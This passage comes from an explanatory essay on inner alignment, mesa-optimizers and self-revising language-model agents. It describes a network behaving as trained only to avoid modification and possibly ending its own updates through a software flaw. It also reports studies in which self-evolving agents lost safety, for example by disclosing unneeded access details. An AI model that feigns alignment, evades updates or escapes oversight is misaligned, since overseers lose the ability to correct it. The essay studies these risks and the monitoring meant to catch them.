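Continued learning also affects deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves as its training objective requires only so that it won't be modified. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose goal is to reach corner B of a grid, although the base objective is to reach corner A. The network runs for five episodes and is updated only after each of the first two. If it goes to B in the first episode, the update changes its goal to A, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes and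 to B in the rest, it reaches B three times. But if updates followed all five episodes, it could reach B only once no matter when it tried, so waiting would gain it nothing. Hubinger and colleagues warn that such a network might instead find a way to end the updates itself, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the software it runs on.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" lists further training among the situations in which the base objective and the mesa-objective may turn out to differ. When it was published in 2019, there were fewer kinds of systems that learned after release. Many language-model agents now rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools while their weights stay fixed, so feedback continues to change what they do after training in the usual sense has ended.

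*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents of this kind as simulated personal assistants. Each of 48 sequences had five tasks on which the agent could revise itself, followed by five safety tests with revision switched off. An unchanged copy took the same tests. Across three language models, the agents that had revised themselves completed more of the later tasks in all but one comparison. They also had safety failures that the unchanged copies did not, such as disclosing access details that a task didn't require.

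These results do not show how common such failures are, because Das and colleagues searched for them. Their program rewrote each safety test up to five times to find a version that the revised agent failed and the unchanged one passed. But the design shows how the problem can arise. The agents received feedback on task completion and never saw their safety scores, so their revisions responded to completion alone. Completion had the same role for these agents as ending an episode had for the pit-favoring rule.

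Safety also declined in experiments that did not search for failures. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents that learned from stored experience in a simulated household and were tested for safety every 20 steps. The success rate of attacks rose sharply and then stayed high, although all the stored experience came from harmless tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a similar decline in models that trained their own weights on data they had generated, even when the data contained nothing explicitly unsafe. The proposed remedy is a short round of safety training afterwards, which in effect restores a criterion that the self-training had left out.

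### Whether gradient descent already has a gap

The extended maze assumes that the outer loop optimizes the criterion its designers gave it. Edouard Harris questioned this in 2020, in *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent*. Gradient descent stops changing the parameters wherever the gradient is zero, which can happen at a poor solution as well as the best one. So two runs that differ only in their starting points can end with equally small gradients but different losses. Harris concluded that gradient descent's true objective is to make the gradients small, which only sometimes coincides with low loss. On this view, the person who sets up the training is the base optimizer, and gradient descent is already a mesa-optimizer with its own objective.

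A loss with one parameter is enough to test the argument:

$$L(x) = \frac{x^4}{4} - \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{x}{10}$$

The loss curve has two minima, one at $x = -1.05$ with a loss of −0.35 and one at $x = 0.95$ with a loss of −0.15. A local maximum at $x = 0.10$ separates them. With small steps, a run that starts at 0 reaches the left minimum, while a run that starts at 0.2 reaches the right one, which has a higher loss. Harris is therefore right that gradient descent can stop short of what its designers want.

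But gradient descent is not minimizing the gradient. At 0.2 the slope is −0.09, and the quickest way to reduce its magnitude would be to climb left to the crest, where the slope is zero. Gradient descent moves right instead, and the slope steepens to −0.28 on the way down before it shrinks to zero at the bottom. Harris conceded in the comments that the proposed form of the mesa-objective was wrong. One commenter had suggested calling the end points stable equilibria, which describes where the process can settle without attributing a goal to it.

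Where gradient descent can settle depends on more than the loss. *How Does Gradient Descent Work?* (Cohen, 2026) calls it the simplest optimizer in deep learning that researchers don't yet understand, and starts from the fact that it oscillates where the loss curves too sharply. In the example, the better minimum has a curvature of 2.29 and the worse one 1.68, so with a step size of 1, gradient descent oscillates around the better minimum but not the worse one. A run that starts near the better minimum ends up jumping between about −1.19 and −0.80 forever, while a run that starts at 0.5 settles at the worse minimum. Two update rules applied to the same loss can therefore produce different networks, which is one reason a correct meta-objective doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

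*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) offers a way to describe such shortfalls without a second objective. It splits the difference in loss between the trained model and the best possible one into three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(f_{\hat\theta}) - \mathcal{L}(f^*) = \text{optimization error} + \text{estimation error} + \text{approximation error}$$

Optimization error arises when training doesn't find the best parameters for its data, as when it settles in the worse valley, with a loss of 0.20. Estimation error arises when the data differ from the situations that matter, and approximation error arises when no setting of the parameters could match the ideal. According to the paper, some writers call the whole difference from the ideal inner misalignment. That lumps together very different faults. The red-seeking network is mostly a case of estimation error, because nothing in its training data separated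 doors from red things. This fault could arise even if gradient descent always found the lowest loss.

### Keeping, narrowing or dropping the terms

One way to describe systems with many levels is to treat "base" and "mesa" as relative terms for any two neighboring levels, as Hubinger and colleagues' discussion of chains of AI services suggests. Harris defended this usage in a comment on a later post by Hubinger. If a researcher builds an agent, the researcher is the base optimizer and the agent is a mesa-optimizer. If that agent builds another agent to do its work, the second agent is a mesa-mesa-optimizer relative to the researcher. This usage works well for AI systems that design training algorithms, since the designer in the middle may have aims of its own.

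Hubinger replied that this was a valid but unhelpful way of looking at it, because gradient descent isn't an agent in a meaningful sense and isn't trying to do anything. Harris answered that the scheme should also cover optimizers that are agents. The more serious difficulty is that calling a learned rule a mesa-optimizer implies that it has an objective to compare with the one above. The pit-favoring rule has only two weights and does not search for anything, yet the teaching gap is real.

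Relative terms also encourage people to judge a chain one link at a time. If each of the three gaps stays closed in 95% of buildings, and failures are independent, all three stay closed in only 86%. Failures can also cancel, as they did for the robot with the red exits, so this figure doesn't give the share of buildings that the robot manages to leave.

Hubinger proposed narrowing the terms. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) applies inner alignment only to mesa-optimizers in the strict 2019 sense, and uses a broader term, objective robustness, for any system whose apparent objective stays in line with the base objective in new situations. The narrower definition is more precise. If a network contains an explicit objective, someone who found it could predict what the network would seek in a maze unlike any in its training. Textbooks still teach the concept this way, and *Deep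 Learning for Physicists* (2026) adds that a mesa-optimizer could arise even in a model trained to predict the next word.

The narrow definition leaves out too much. A robot that reaches red things by habit ends up in the same wrong place as one that plans a route to them, but only the second counts under the definition. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, whole populations came to give up immediate reward for later reward, although no part of them represented later reward. Hubinger was unsure whether even humans qualify, and guessed that they do but are not central examples. Nobody can yet reliably tell whether a large network contains a search, so it is often unclear under this definition whether a failure was one of inner alignment.

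A third group would drop the terms and talk about how behavior generalizes. Turner was an early critic of the division. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) describes the usual strategy as writing a loss function that captures what people want, training an AI on it, and getting the AI to care about nothing else. Turner holds that each step adds either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. A learned rule in the middle would make the strategy even harder, because the rule would have to optimize only for the meta-objective and the policy only for the rule's targets.

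*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes to reduce alignment to generalization. It defines the problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy used for learning, which includes the training data as well as the loss function. This makes the division between outer and inner alignment look rather arbitrary. If the data are part of the objective, the standard example of an inner failure, in which a model is trained only on red doors, becomes an outer failure because the mistake was in the objective.

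Hubinger has partly moved in this direction. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he describes inner alignment as the problem of keeping models from generalizing in misaligned ways. But he also describes it as ensuring that they behave well "for the right reasons", so that people can trust them in situations where checking isn't possible.

The best argument against speaking only of a system's behavior is that the reasons for that behavior matter. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to a 2025 essay on predicting AI motivations, points out that very similar behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes afterwards, depending on what motivated it. One system might score well because it wants reward, another because it wants the power a high score will bring later, and a third because it has picked up a mix of habits that happen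 to score well.

This is a good reason to study mechanisms, but studying them doesn't require the words "base" and "mesa". For learned rules, it is probably clearest to speak of generalization and say what is generalizing. A rule generalizes from the learners and environments used in its meta-training to new ones, and a policy generalizes from its training mazes to new mazes. The narrow term "mesa-objective" can then be reserved for systems in which somebody has found an objective.

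### What to inspect, and when to inspect it again

Which objective matters most in practice depends on what can still change. In the table, "policy" includes any memory or instructions the system keeps between tasks.

| What changes in use | What to inspect | What can make a test of the policy out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The policy's goal | Situations unlike those in the test |
| The policy, under a frozen rule | Also the rule's targets | Also any update to the policy |
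| The policy and the rule | Also the meta-objective | Also any update to the rule, once it reaches the policy |

Test results for the rule stay valid longer than test results for the policy, because a frozen rule stays the same while it changes its learners. To test the rule, engineers would have to let it train fresh learners in varied environments, including some with pits, and see what those learners come to seek. A rule that passes could still produce a policy with the wrong goal, for example if the learner sees only red doors during training.

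A rule's targets are harder to read directly than a reward function. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), the paper on DiscoRL, examined the predictions that its rule had learners make. These predictions carried information about upcoming large rewards and about how random the learner's future choices would be. This is useful, but it falls well short of establishing what the rule is training learners to do.

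One safeguard for systems that update themselves is to test each change as it arrives. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), such tests agreed with later performance on unseen episodes only about 56% of the time. Accepting fewer changes reduced the number of visible setbacks but did not make the judgments more accurate. When the rules of the task changed, a cautious system could also keep an instruction that no longer applied.

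Small risks also add up. If each update has a 1% chance of breaking a property that engineers have confirmed, and nothing restores it, the chance that the property survives 100 updates is 37%. In the household experiments, safety fell fastest at the beginning, which suggests testing most often then. Keeping an unchanged copy for comparison, as Das and colleagues did, helps show whether the updates caused a failure. They also found that monitoring an agent's written reasoning could catch unsafe behavior with few false alarms.

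Often the inspector is itself a trained system. Das and colleagues, for example, used a language model to judge both task completion and safety. An inspector trained only on red doors might approve the red-seeking robot. Hubinger and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem in 2019, when they considered a base optimizer able to detect misaligned objectives in the networks it trains. Engineers might need a third optimizer to train that base optimizer, and the inner alignment problem could then recur between the two.
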